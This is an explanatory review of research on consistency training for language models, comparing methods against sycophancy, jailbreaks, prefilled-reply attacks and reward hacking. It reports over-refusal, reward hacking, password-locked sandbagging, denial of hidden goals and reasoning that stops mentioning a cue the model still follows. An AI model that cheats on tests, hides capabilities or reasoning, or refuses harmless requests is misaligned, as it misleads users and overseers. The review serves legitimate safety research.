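The sycophancy gains on this model were small. ACT's 0.7-point gain is within the margin of error. BCT's is clearer, but the model still chose the user's wrong answer 10.8% of the time. If errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, a model that ignored suggestions completely would choose that answer about 3.6% of the time. By this estimate, BCT removed about a third of the suggestion's effect. Both methods helped the open Gemma models much more. On Gemma 3 27B, the rate of avoiding wrong suggestions rose from 67.8% to 80.1% with ACT and 79.5% with BCT.

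BCT nearly eliminated the jailbreaks, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless WildJailbreak requests from about 2% to over 25%. These requests were chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, and the two sets of harmless requests are small (86 and 105). Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit needless refusals, and they expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would help. ACT caused fewer refusals on WildJailbreak, but about half of the ClearHarm attacks still worked.

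Because a safe refusal is not the same as an honest answer, the jailbreak results show only that the training can make a model keep to a policy under pressure, whatever the model believes.

### Fresh and stale training data

Developers could also reduce sycophancy by training a model on a fixed set of good responses, but Irpan and colleagues argue that such sets go stale. If the developers change their guidelines, training on the old responses teaches the old policy. If a weaker model wrote the responses, training on them can make a stronger model less capable. BCT avoids both problems by having the model generate its own target responses just before training, and ACT doesn't use target responses.

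The first advantage follows from the design, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5's responses cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT left it at 89.1%. In the jailbreak tests, the older responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only one generation behind. The model trained on them answered more harmless requests than the BCT model did, and its MMLU score was only half a point lower. Older responses may do serious harm only when they come from a model much weaker than the one being trained.

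### Training on the model's own mistakes

BCT's targets are up to date when training starts, but they stay fixed as the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) that models tend to memorise the surface features of such fixed examples. Their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), has the model respond to a prompt that contains the cue and grades the response.

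The grader, or "teacher", is a frozen copy of the original model that sees only the clean prompt. For each word (strictly, each token) yₜ that the model in training writes, the penalty is

δₜ = log p(yₜ | earlier words, prompt with cue) − log p_teacher(yₜ | earlier words, clean prompt)

Suppose the user suggests C, and the model in training gives "C" a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gives it 0.1. The penalty for writing "C" is log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, so training makes that answer less likely. OPCT corrects the model's own mistakes, including those partway through its reasoning, whereas BCT would only show the model a correct response.

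Han and colleagues tested both methods on three open models for each problem. The first three rows of the table show the biased reasoning rate after sycophancy training, and the other rows show performance on standard tests after jailbreak training.

| Result (%) | Before training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effect of a wrong suggestion* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
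| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| *Ability after jailbreak training* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, following instructions (IFEval) | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |

OPCT reduced the effect of suggestions more than BCT on every model. It also held up better when Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write jailbreaks against each defended model. The attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time against models trained with neither method. The paper's summaries of BCT's performance are inconsistent, but its detailed results give success rates of 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% against BCT on the three models, and at most 1.2% against OPCT.

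The 0% for BCT was on gpt-oss-20b, which could solve hardly any mathematics problems after the same training. A model in that state would fail to help an attacker anyway.

The title's claim of minimal loss in ability is overstated, since Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points in both science and mathematics after OPCT. The comparison may also be unfair to BCT, because its jailbreak runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the OPCT runs. Irpan and colleagues saw no such collapse when they used BCT on Gemma and Gemini. OPCT also needs more computation, since the model must write new responses throughout training.

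### Other places to enforce agreement

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention controls how much each word draws on the words before it, and the MLP transforms the result. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed a consistency method for each part in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activations inside the MLP on the prompts with and without the cue. Its loss is 1 − cos(h_cue, h_clean), averaged over layers and shared words, which is zero when the two sets of activations point in the same direction. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each attention head distributes its weight over earlier words. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions that stays finite even when one of them gives zero weight to a word. Both methods update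 only the attention parameters, so the model has to learn to route information around the cue.

Both worked well on suggested answers. Averaged over five models, the bias that remained on held-out questions was 1.9% of its original size with AttCT and 19% with MLPCT, and both beat BCT. Gautam and colleagues then tried all the methods on new problems:

- *Personas*: The prompt contains harmless facts about someone's life, and the model starts to speak as that person. Training used only facts about Hitler, and the test covered 44 figures, both harmful and benign.
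- *Prefilled replies*: An attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there.
- *Frustration*: A user rejects the model's answers up to 20 times in a row, and some models begin to write as if they were distressed.

| Result | Before training | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a harmful persona (%) | 93 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
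| Safety score with a benign persona (0–100) | 90 | 100 | 96 | 60 | 98 |
| Extra compliance due to a prefilled reply, Llama 3.1 8B (points) | 52 | 0 | 50 | – | 46 |
| Highly frustrated by turn 20, Gemma 3 27B (%) | 62.4 | 0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 84.8 |

MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any persona, but the model's replies became worse when the facts described someone like Marie Curie. Methods that match activations get no training signal from prefilled replies, because a model reads from left to right and its activations on the prompt are the same whether or not an attacker has written the start of the reply. MLPCT on its own made the model perform worse here, so Gautam and colleagues give attack results only for MLPCT combined with BCT. Frustration builds up over a whole conversation, most of which has no counterpart in the clean prompt. In a forum post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues suggest,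 as a rule of thumb, matching activations when a cue surrounds an otherwise identical question and matching outputs when the fault develops over the course of the response.

BCT also worked on a fault that developers had introduced. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave generally. Developers can limit this by placing a prompt that describes the bad behaviour before each example, so that the model associates the behaviour with the prompt. But the behaviour returns when someone uses that prompt again. Gautam and colleagues treated the prompt as the cue and trained the model to respond as it did when the prompt was absent. Misaligned responses fell to nearly zero on three models, and paraphrases of the prompt also lost most of their effect.

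Training against one problem sometimes helped with another. BCT on jailbreaks cut the effect of suggested answers on Gemma 3 27B to 42% of its original size. Gautam and colleagues also claim that BCT against frustration raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 0.49 to 0.87. But an appendix gives the same two numbers as the rate at which the model *refused* harmful requests, which would be an improvement. The claim is unreliable until someone resolves the discrepancy.

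The main text reports that ability stayed within 0.02% of the original, but the appendices show larger losses. After frustration training, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 78.6% to between 74.3% and 77.5%, depending on the method. ACT against prefilled replies lowered Llama's from 59.4% to 50.6%.

A model can stop copying a suggested letter in a multiple-choice test and still tell users what they want to hear about politics, which limits what any of the sycophancy scores can show. After AttCT, the effect of a suggested answer on Gemma 3 4B fell from 51.7% to 0.5%, but the model still gave the sycophantic answer to 76.6% of the questions in an Anthropic set that covers opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. According to Gautam and colleagues, this set resists every current consistency method.

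### Is the clean answer the honest one?

All these methods treat the answer a model gives without the cue as the standard. They make the model more honest if it believes that answer and the cue leads it to give a different one.

Han and colleagues give examples in which this training seems to make a model more honest. In one, they asked Qwen3-8B which factor raises the risk of lung cancer and added that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. The untrained model's reasoning cited a study that pointed to high doses of beta-carotene and identified this as the likely answer, but the model then chose saturated fat because of the expert. The BCT-trained model did the same, while the OPCT-trained model answered beta-carotene. In this example, the model's reasoning is evidence of what it believed, and OPCT brought its answer into line with that belief. These are selected examples, and nobody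 has counted how often sycophantic answers come with such evidence.

In other cases the model may have no belief to restore. Ren and colleagues count an unpressured answer as a belief only if the model's answers to related questions agree with it. BCT doesn't include this check. GPT-3.5's answers varied so much between paraphrases that many of its clean answers probably depended on wording. If a model answers a clean question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the training targets sampled from it will be split the same way. Training on many of these samples should teach the model to give the same 60/40 split when the cue is present, which removes the cue's influence without giving the model a settled view.

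The model's answer without the cue can also be an honest mistake. Irpan and colleagues point out that their methods enforce consistency even on questions the model gets wrong, unlike an earlier method that relied on correct labels. This is right for training honesty, but it limits the gain in truthfulness. After OPCT, the three models still chose the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time on average. Their average biased reasoning rate was 2.4%, so they would have made about 70% of those errors without the user's suggestion.

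The more serious case is when the model lies even without the irrelevant cue. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so they selected requests that it already refused. Selecting honest answers is harder, because developers would need to know what the model believes. If a model conceals something whenever a subject comes up, it will do so whether or not the user gives an opinion, and the training will reinforce the concealment.

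No prompt removes every pressure on a model's answers. Even the clean prompt shows the model that it is an assistant talking to a person. A model that always says what people would find convincing, like the Alignment Research Center's human simulator, would do so on both prompts. Its answers would already match, so the loss would not change it.

The frustration experiment shows how the choice of training target can work against honesty. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma to write calmly after repeated rejection. The targets were calm replies to the original request, some of which another model may have rewritten for tone. It is unknown whether Gemma has anything like distress. But if its frustrated words reflected an internal state that persisted after training, the calm replies would be less honest than the frustrated ones. The researchers measured what Gemma wrote and whether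 it ended the conversation, but neither measure shows whether it had such a state or whether the state persisted.

The training also discourages a model from mentioning the cue, because the clean response never mentions it. If the cue still has some influence on the model's answers, the model may not disclose that influence.

### When the cue is evidence

A user's opinion is sometimes a good reason to change an answer. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2, and C and D 0.1 each. A user says that the answer is B. If users who say such things are right 80% of the time, and otherwise choose evenly among the wrong options, the probabilities after hearing the user are proportional to:

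- A: 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.040
- B: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160
- C and D together: 0.2 × 0.067 = 0.013

B now has a probability of 75%, so a model that reported its best judgement would switch to B. If the user had chosen at random, A would have stayed at 60%. Ignoring the user's choice is therefore correct only when it carries no information about which option is right.

Chua and colleagues chose the suggestions in their training data at random, so the suggestions carried no information about the right answer. Outside the training data, users often know something. They may have looked up the answer or be asking about their own work. A model that has learned to disregard their suggestions will be more consistent but less accurate, and will give answers that the evidence it has no longer supports.

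The training can also teach a model to reject corrections. At GPT-3.5's accuracy of 62.9%, with four options and random suggestions, the clean answer would be wrong and the suggestion right in about 9% of pairs (0.371 × 0.25), and BCT would train the model to keep its mistake in each of them. Han and colleagues used only wrong suggestions, which avoids this problem but could teach the model that users are usually wrong. Their results don't suggest that this happened on average, because the trained models still leaned slightly towards the user's answer.

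None of these experiments tested whether a trained model would accept a correct suggestion from a reliable source. The suggested answers were all wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every suggestion. Han and colleagues treat the expert in the lung cancer example as a false authority, which is fair because they made the expert up. But the model could only have known that by judging that its own evidence was stronger. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell on tasks that depend on the user's text, which hints that the training may also make models ignore useful information. Irpan and colleagues accept that their models might learn to ignore too much.

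In another experiment, Han and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement because the added text was useful. They gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and trained the model to respond as if it had the same fact. When asked for a toddler's snack with whole cherry tomatoes, the trained model warned of the choking hazard without being given the fact. OPCT beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third, although Llama 3.1 8B became worse at answering harmless requests.

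Choosing which prompt's answer the model should copy therefore requires judging which prompt contains the better evidence. For a random suggestion in a multiple-choice test, the developers know which prompt is better because they wrote the suggestion. For a real user's opinion, they would have to know how reliable the user is, and consistency training has no term for reliability. Gautam and colleagues mention rate matching, a newer method that doesn't need exact pairs of prompts, but someone must still decide which differences between prompts should not affect the answer.

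## When does consistency training make a model worse?

A model that has learned to ignore every suggestion will also ignore correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured this effect in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained each of two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four consistency methods, including BCT, ACT and AttCT.

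One experiment used questions that a model got wrong on its own, and added a suggestion of either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less often. Depending on the method, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

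The training data partly explain this. The suggestion was correct for 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but BCT's target is the model's answer without the suggestion. For 144 of those 239 questions, Gemma's target contradicted the correct suggestion, so about 12% of the training examples with a suggestion taught the model to reject a correction. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT with targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right. Those models accepted more correct suggestions than models trained with standard BCT, but also more wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewards the right answer under both kinds of suggestion has apparently done better, but it needs correct answers to train on.

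The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT reduced the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama follow them slightly more often than before training. A few attention heads carry the suggestion to the answer. Resetting those heads to their state on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training, so the suggestion was still affecting answers through them. These results come from two small models that answered with a single letter, and several of the analyses were not planned in advance.

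### Seven methods on models with known faults

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked what happens when the model has a serious fault before consistency training begins. They worked in three phases:

1. They fine-tuned an open model to show one fault, which made it a model organism.
2. They gave this model new prompts (500 in their worked example) and used a consistency method to turn its own responses into training labels.
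3. They fine-tuned the model on those labels and measured the fault again.

BCT and ACT skip the labels and train on pairs of prompts instead. Five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, four faults and five random seeds make 100 model organisms. Two 70-billion-parameter models with one seed each add eight more. The faults were:

- *Reward hacking*: The model cheats at tasks, for example by writing code that works only on the known test cases. The average rate after phase 1 was 76%.
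- *Emergent misalignment*: The model has learned to give risky financial advice and now gives harmful answers on other subjects too (18%).
- *Spurious correlation*: The model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance" (40%).
- *Sycophancy*: The model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors (78%). About 20 training examples were enough to produce this, even though the users in those examples were always right.

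The five methods that generate labels work as follows:

- *Self-confidence* samples three responses and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per word.
- *Diverse decoding* produces three responses with different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- *Multi-view consistency* keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning.
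- *Self-refinement* has the model improve its own draft.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model score its response from 0 to 5, then trains on the response with the score attached.

The table gives the average change in how often each fault occurred, in percentage points, for the models of up to 20 billion parameters. A negative number is an improvement. The percentage in brackets is the share of runs in which the fault became less common. In the last row, the model trained only on its most likely response to each prompt.

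| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
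| Self-rewarding | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |
| ACT | −55.2 (100%) | −17.2 (95%) | +9.5 (30%) | +18.8 (10%) |
| BCT | −48.5 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) | −13.2 (70%) | +10.0 (35%) |
| Control: own responses, no selection | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | +1.2 (40%) | −0.7 (30%) |

Six of the seven methods raised average sycophancy. Across all methods and model sizes, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, while reward hacking fell in 63%, emergent misalignment in 72%, and spurious correlation in almost exactly half. Results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points, and reward hacking didn't fall in a fifth of the runs.

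ACT and BCT produced the largest improvements, but they may also have made the models much less capable. Models trained with these methods scored 28.2% and 25.7% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. A model that can hardly answer a question may also be unable to cheat at a task. The extent of the damage is unclear because the paper's averages by method don't match its averages by model.

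The drop in emergent misalignment was also mostly in milder cases. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The misalignment rate fell by 6.7 percentage points when answers below 40 counted as misaligned, but by only 1.6 percentage points when the cutoff was 20. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs.

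### Picking the best of several samples

Several of these methods generate a few candidate responses and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this can make a fault more common. For a given prompt, let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as s rises, the highest-scoring of k independent samples is at least as likely to show the fault as a single sample, and increasing k never lowers that probability. If η never rises with s, picking the highest-scoring sample never makes the fault more common, and neither does increasing k.

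The result holds because the highest of k scores tends to be higher than the score of a single random sample, and the chance that the selected response shows the fault is the average of η at that highest score. Selection therefore makes the fault more common if η rises with the score, and less common if η falls.

Suppose 40% of a model's responses are sycophantic and these always score higher than the rest. The highest-scoring of three responses is then sycophantic unless all three are honest, so the method selects a sycophantic response 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of the time. If the sycophantic responses always score lowest, the method selects one only when all three are sycophantic, which happens 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. With eight samples, these rates become 98.3% and 0.07%. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 40% for any number of samples.

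The score may be unrelated to what the developers want. Self-confidence rewards the response that the model is most likely to write. If the model has learned to confirm whatever the user says, that response might well be a confirmation.

### Why did sycophancy rise and reward hacking fall?

The proposition explains little of what Africa and Mani observed. They sorted responses by score into ten groups and measured how common the fault was in each. In most cases the groups differed by less than 10 percentage points. For example, the rate of reward hacking on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 47% to 56%, so even a method that always picked from the worst group could not have raised the rate by more than 9 points.

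The effect also depended on the number of candidates. With one candidate, and so no selection, self-rewarding reduced reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B by 22.0%, but with eight it had no effect. Self-confidence reduced it by 17.1% with one candidate, almost as much as with four, its best number (19.5%). Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking with one candidate but increased it with two.

They conclude that the main cause is the shift in the model's training data. A consistency method replaces the varied responses a model would normally give with labels that differ in style and content, and fine-tuning on these labels changes the model even if the method hasn't chosen good responses over bad ones. They also tried replacing half the labels with another model's. With labels from another 8-billion-parameter model, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. With labels from a 70-billion-parameter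 model, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. Both starting figures are for the same condition, with no labels replaced, so the gap between them gives some idea of the noise.

The control in the last row of the table, which trained the model on its own responses without any selection, fits this account for reward hacking and emergent misalignment because it reduced both. But it didn't raise average sycophancy, whereas self-confidence, self-refinement and self-rewarding did. Africa and Mani therefore attribute the rise to selection and refinement, but the cause remains uncertain. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that scores barely predict the fault, since the sycophancy curves were also roughly flat. The control also used the single most likely response while most of the other methods sampled at random, which might explain part of the difference.

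Africa and Mani argue that the faults behave differently because sycophancy is stable and reward hacking is not. Consistency training should strengthen a behaviour that is already uniform and weaken one that keeps changing. Sycophantic responses follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward-hacking responses vary widely. Some repeat the same question to inflate a count, and others try to guess the test cases. When Africa and Mani compared the labels that an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts, the difference was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This is an indirect measure of stability, because a behaviour could differ between models while being stable within each.

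In the larger models, with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that a larger model cheats more coherently, which would make the fault stable. If so, developers can't assume that a fault that is stable in one model is stable in others. But the ten runs come from only two models with one seed each, and Africa and Mani proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

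The pattern for sycophancy also appeared when an independent reward model picked the responses, a common step in training commercial chatbots. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 points on average. Africa and Mani did not test models that deceive in pursuit of a goal, but they expect such deception to be coherent, so they think consistency training would tend to entrench it. Even if it didn't, the training would have little to correct in a model whose deceptive answers already look consistent.

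### The conflict over sycophancy

Chua and colleagues found that BCT greatly reduced GPT-3.5's tendency to follow a user's suggestion, and Irpan and colleagues reported that both BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy. But Africa and Mani found that both methods increased sycophancy on average. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Studies where sycophancy fell | Africa and Mani |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Ordinary assistants | Models fine-tuned to confirm users' answers, some of them never trained as assistants |
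| Clean prompt | A multiple-choice question | A request to find a greatest common divisor |
| Prompt with the cue | The same question plus a suggested option | The user's own wrong answer, with a request to check it |
| Test | Whether the model picks the suggested option | Whether a judge model says the response agreed with the user |

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to differences in the starting models. An ordinary assistant is usually not sycophantic on a clean prompt, so training it to copy its clean response reinforces good behaviour. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the clean responses were often sycophantic too. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, by Gautam and Shah, reports a success for BCT that fits this explanation. Their model's fault appeared mainly when a particular prompt was present, so its responses without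 that prompt were good ones to copy.

But this can't be the whole explanation. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The user hasn't offered an answer, so the model has nothing to agree with.

The prompt pairs may be part of the problem. In the earlier studies, both prompts contain the same question. Here, one prompt asks for a calculation and the other asks "Is this right?", so a natural response to one is not a natural response to the other. ACT also compares activations over the text that the two prompts share at the end, but the example prompts end in different words. An appendix describes BCT as matching the model's word probabilities over that same shared text, while the original method trained the model on a complete response. If the appendix is accurate, this version taught the model much less about how to answer the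 user.

Damage to the models could also have raised the measured rate of agreement with the user. The judge had to label every response as either agreeing with the user or correcting them, and a model that could no longer calculate a greatest common divisor would have difficulty correcting a user's mistake.

The evidence against BCT is also weaker than the evidence against ACT. Sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs with BCT, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.26). With ACT, it fell in only 2 of 20 (p = 0.0004).

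Ordinary assistant training seems to offer some protection. Averaged over the five methods that generate labels, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version trained as an assistant. Gupta and colleagues also used assistant versions, and all four of their methods reduced the influence of the suggestions used in training. In their control, the model trained on its own answers without any suggestions. This achieved two thirds of BCT's improvement on Gemma but made Llama follow suggestions more often. So part of what looks like an effect of consistency can come from the model training on its own output, even in ordinary assistants.

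Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before consistency training, and to test the model again afterwards.

### When agreement is the reward

All these experiments trained models only briefly. In reinforcement learning, developers can instead reward agreement repeatedly. The model answers the same question many times, and each response that matches the most common answer earns a reward. Developers don't need to know the correct answers, and the method works as long as the most common answer is usually right.

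Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question in 45% of its samples and a popular wrong answer in 40%. Training that rewards the most common answer can raise the right answer's share to 100%. On another question the shares are reversed, so the same training rewards the wrong answer and the right answer's share can fall from 40% to zero. Average accuracy over the two questions then rises from 42.5% to 50%, but the model gives the wrong answer to the second question every time, and users no longer see the uncertainty that might have warned them.

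A model can also earn the full consistency reward much more easily, by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used majority voting as the reward for reasoning tasks. The models improved at first, but after prolonged training they learned to maximise agreement at the expense of correctness, and their performance suddenly collapsed. Elazar and colleagues had earlier found that BERT became far more consistent but far less accurate when they trained it on the consistency penalty alone.

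Agreement keeps rising during such a collapse, so developers who watch only the reward will think the model is steadily improving. They need some questions with trusted answers to know when to stop training.

### Cues that the model no longer mentions

Another harm doesn't show up in the model's answers. Because BCT also discourages a model from mentioning the cue, the model could stop mentioning a cue it still follows, and anyone reading its reasoning would lose a useful warning.

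Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested for this in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained both models on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on very difficult questions with that cue and five others. They then counted how often the response mentioned the cue, looking only at questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue supported.

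After BCT, both models mentioned the cue used in training much less often, and the same was true on average for the other five cues. A control model trained only on clean prompts mentioned the cues about as often as before, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the drop.

Another possible explanation is that training changes which questions are counted. If BCT mainly corrected the cases where the model had openly discussed the cue, the model would mention the cue less often in the remaining cases even if it had not learned to stay silent about it. GPT-OSS provides some evidence against this, because it mentioned the five new cues much less after BCT, although its average rate of switching to the suggested answer on them did not fall significantly. The word "obfuscation" in the paper's title refers only to this change in behaviour and doesn't imply that the model intended to hide anything.

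### Matching how often something happens

Imran and colleagues propose a method called Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), which scores only the outcome and leaves the rest of the response free. Developers sample many responses to the prompt with the cue and many to the clean prompt, and measure how often the model chooses the suggested answer in each case. Call these rates p and p_ref. For each response to the prompt with the cue, let T be 1 if it chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Its reward is

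−(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

Suppose the model chooses the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a response that doesn't gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. Reinforcement learning therefore makes following the cue less common. The reward shrinks as the two rates converge and is zero when they match. If the rate with the cue fell below 5%, the signs would reverse, so training doesn't push the model to avoid the suggested answer altogether. A response that includes "the user's argument is unconvincing" gets the same reward as one that reaches the same answer without mentioning the argument.

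On the cue used in training, RMCT reduced switching in both models, though less than BCT did. On the five other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With GPT-OSS, RMCT reduced switching on average and BCT did not, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had attributed to it earlier in the conversation. RMCT reduced GPT-OSS's mentions of the cue used in training, but it did not significantly reduce either model's mentions of any of the other five.

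RMCT needed only 64 questions, while BCT needed about 2,000. But RMCT sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all, while BCT trained on 4,096 examples.

The measure of whether a model mentioned the cue was generous, counting any text that would make no sense without the cue, including oblique references that a reader who didn't know about it might miss. Llama also got most of the test questions wrong even without cues. Its accuracy was 13% before training, 16% after BCT and 18% after RMCT, so making it consistent largely meant returning it to its own mistakes. Rewarding only outcomes doesn't guarantee open reasoning, because if nearly every response that follows the cue also mentions it, a penalty on following the cue will reduce mentions too.

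Matching rates can also succeed for the wrong reason. RMCT, the fourth method Gupta and colleagues tested, carried over best to new kinds of cue. But the Gemma model trained with it answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, and a model with a strong preference for D will appear to resist any suggestion of A, B or C. When Gupta and colleagues corrected for this, RMCT removed only 18% of Gemma's cue following when the cue came just after the answer options, compared with 36% for BCT. It was also no better than the other methods at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. The models gave only a letter as their answer, so the tests could not show whether RMCT keeps reasoning open.

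RMCT doesn't need a clean prompt, since developers can pull the rates for several related prompts towards their average. This would help when they can't remove a cue, but it can also make good behaviour worse. In the example above, the average of 40% and 5% is 22.5%, so training would more than quadruple the rate on the prompt where the model had behaved well. Imran and colleagues tested only the version with a clean prompt as the target. They also describe an optional reward that keeps a model's behaviour on the reference prompts close to where it started.

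### Training for honesty directly

Developers can also train a model on examples of honesty. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several ways of making dishonest models more honest in five settings, all based on Claude models that are now old. In two settings, an ordinary Claude model said something false because the prompt put it under pressure or implied that the user meant harm. In the other three, the models had been trained to hide their mathematical ability unless given a password, to deny following a secret instruction, or to deny having a hidden goal.

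The best training data consisted of prompts that encourage deception, paired with honest responses. In one example, the prompt tells the model to play down serious faults in cars. When the user asks whether it has been honest about the brakes, the model admits that it hasn't. None of it came from the five settings, although some of it resembled one of them. Training on this data raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text was clearly less effective, so the models had not simply forgotten how to lie.

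The honesty techniques that Wang and colleagues describe use prompts, changes to the model's activations, and fine-tuning. None of them trains a model to be consistent across inputs. The researchers compared answers to related prompts only to test models. In the setting with harmful users, they asked each question neutrally and again with a hint of bad intent, such as wanting to steal a neighbour's wifi password. They counted the model as honest if its accuracy with the hint was no more than 20 points below its accuracy without it.

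Those pairs could serve as training data for BCT, with the neutral answer as the target. But this would teach the model to give the would-be thief correct instructions, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether an honest answer is preferable if the model can't refuse. In the password setting, the model also shows what it knows when given the password, but developers would have to discover the password first.

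The models with a secret instruction or a hidden goal are harder still. They had learned to deny it whenever someone asked, so developers have no obvious clean prompt that would produce an honest answer to copy. Direct honesty training raised honesty about the hidden goal to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting. The 36% was the lowest result among the five settings, but direct training could at least supply an example of a confession, which consistency training would not have drawn from a model that always denied the goal.
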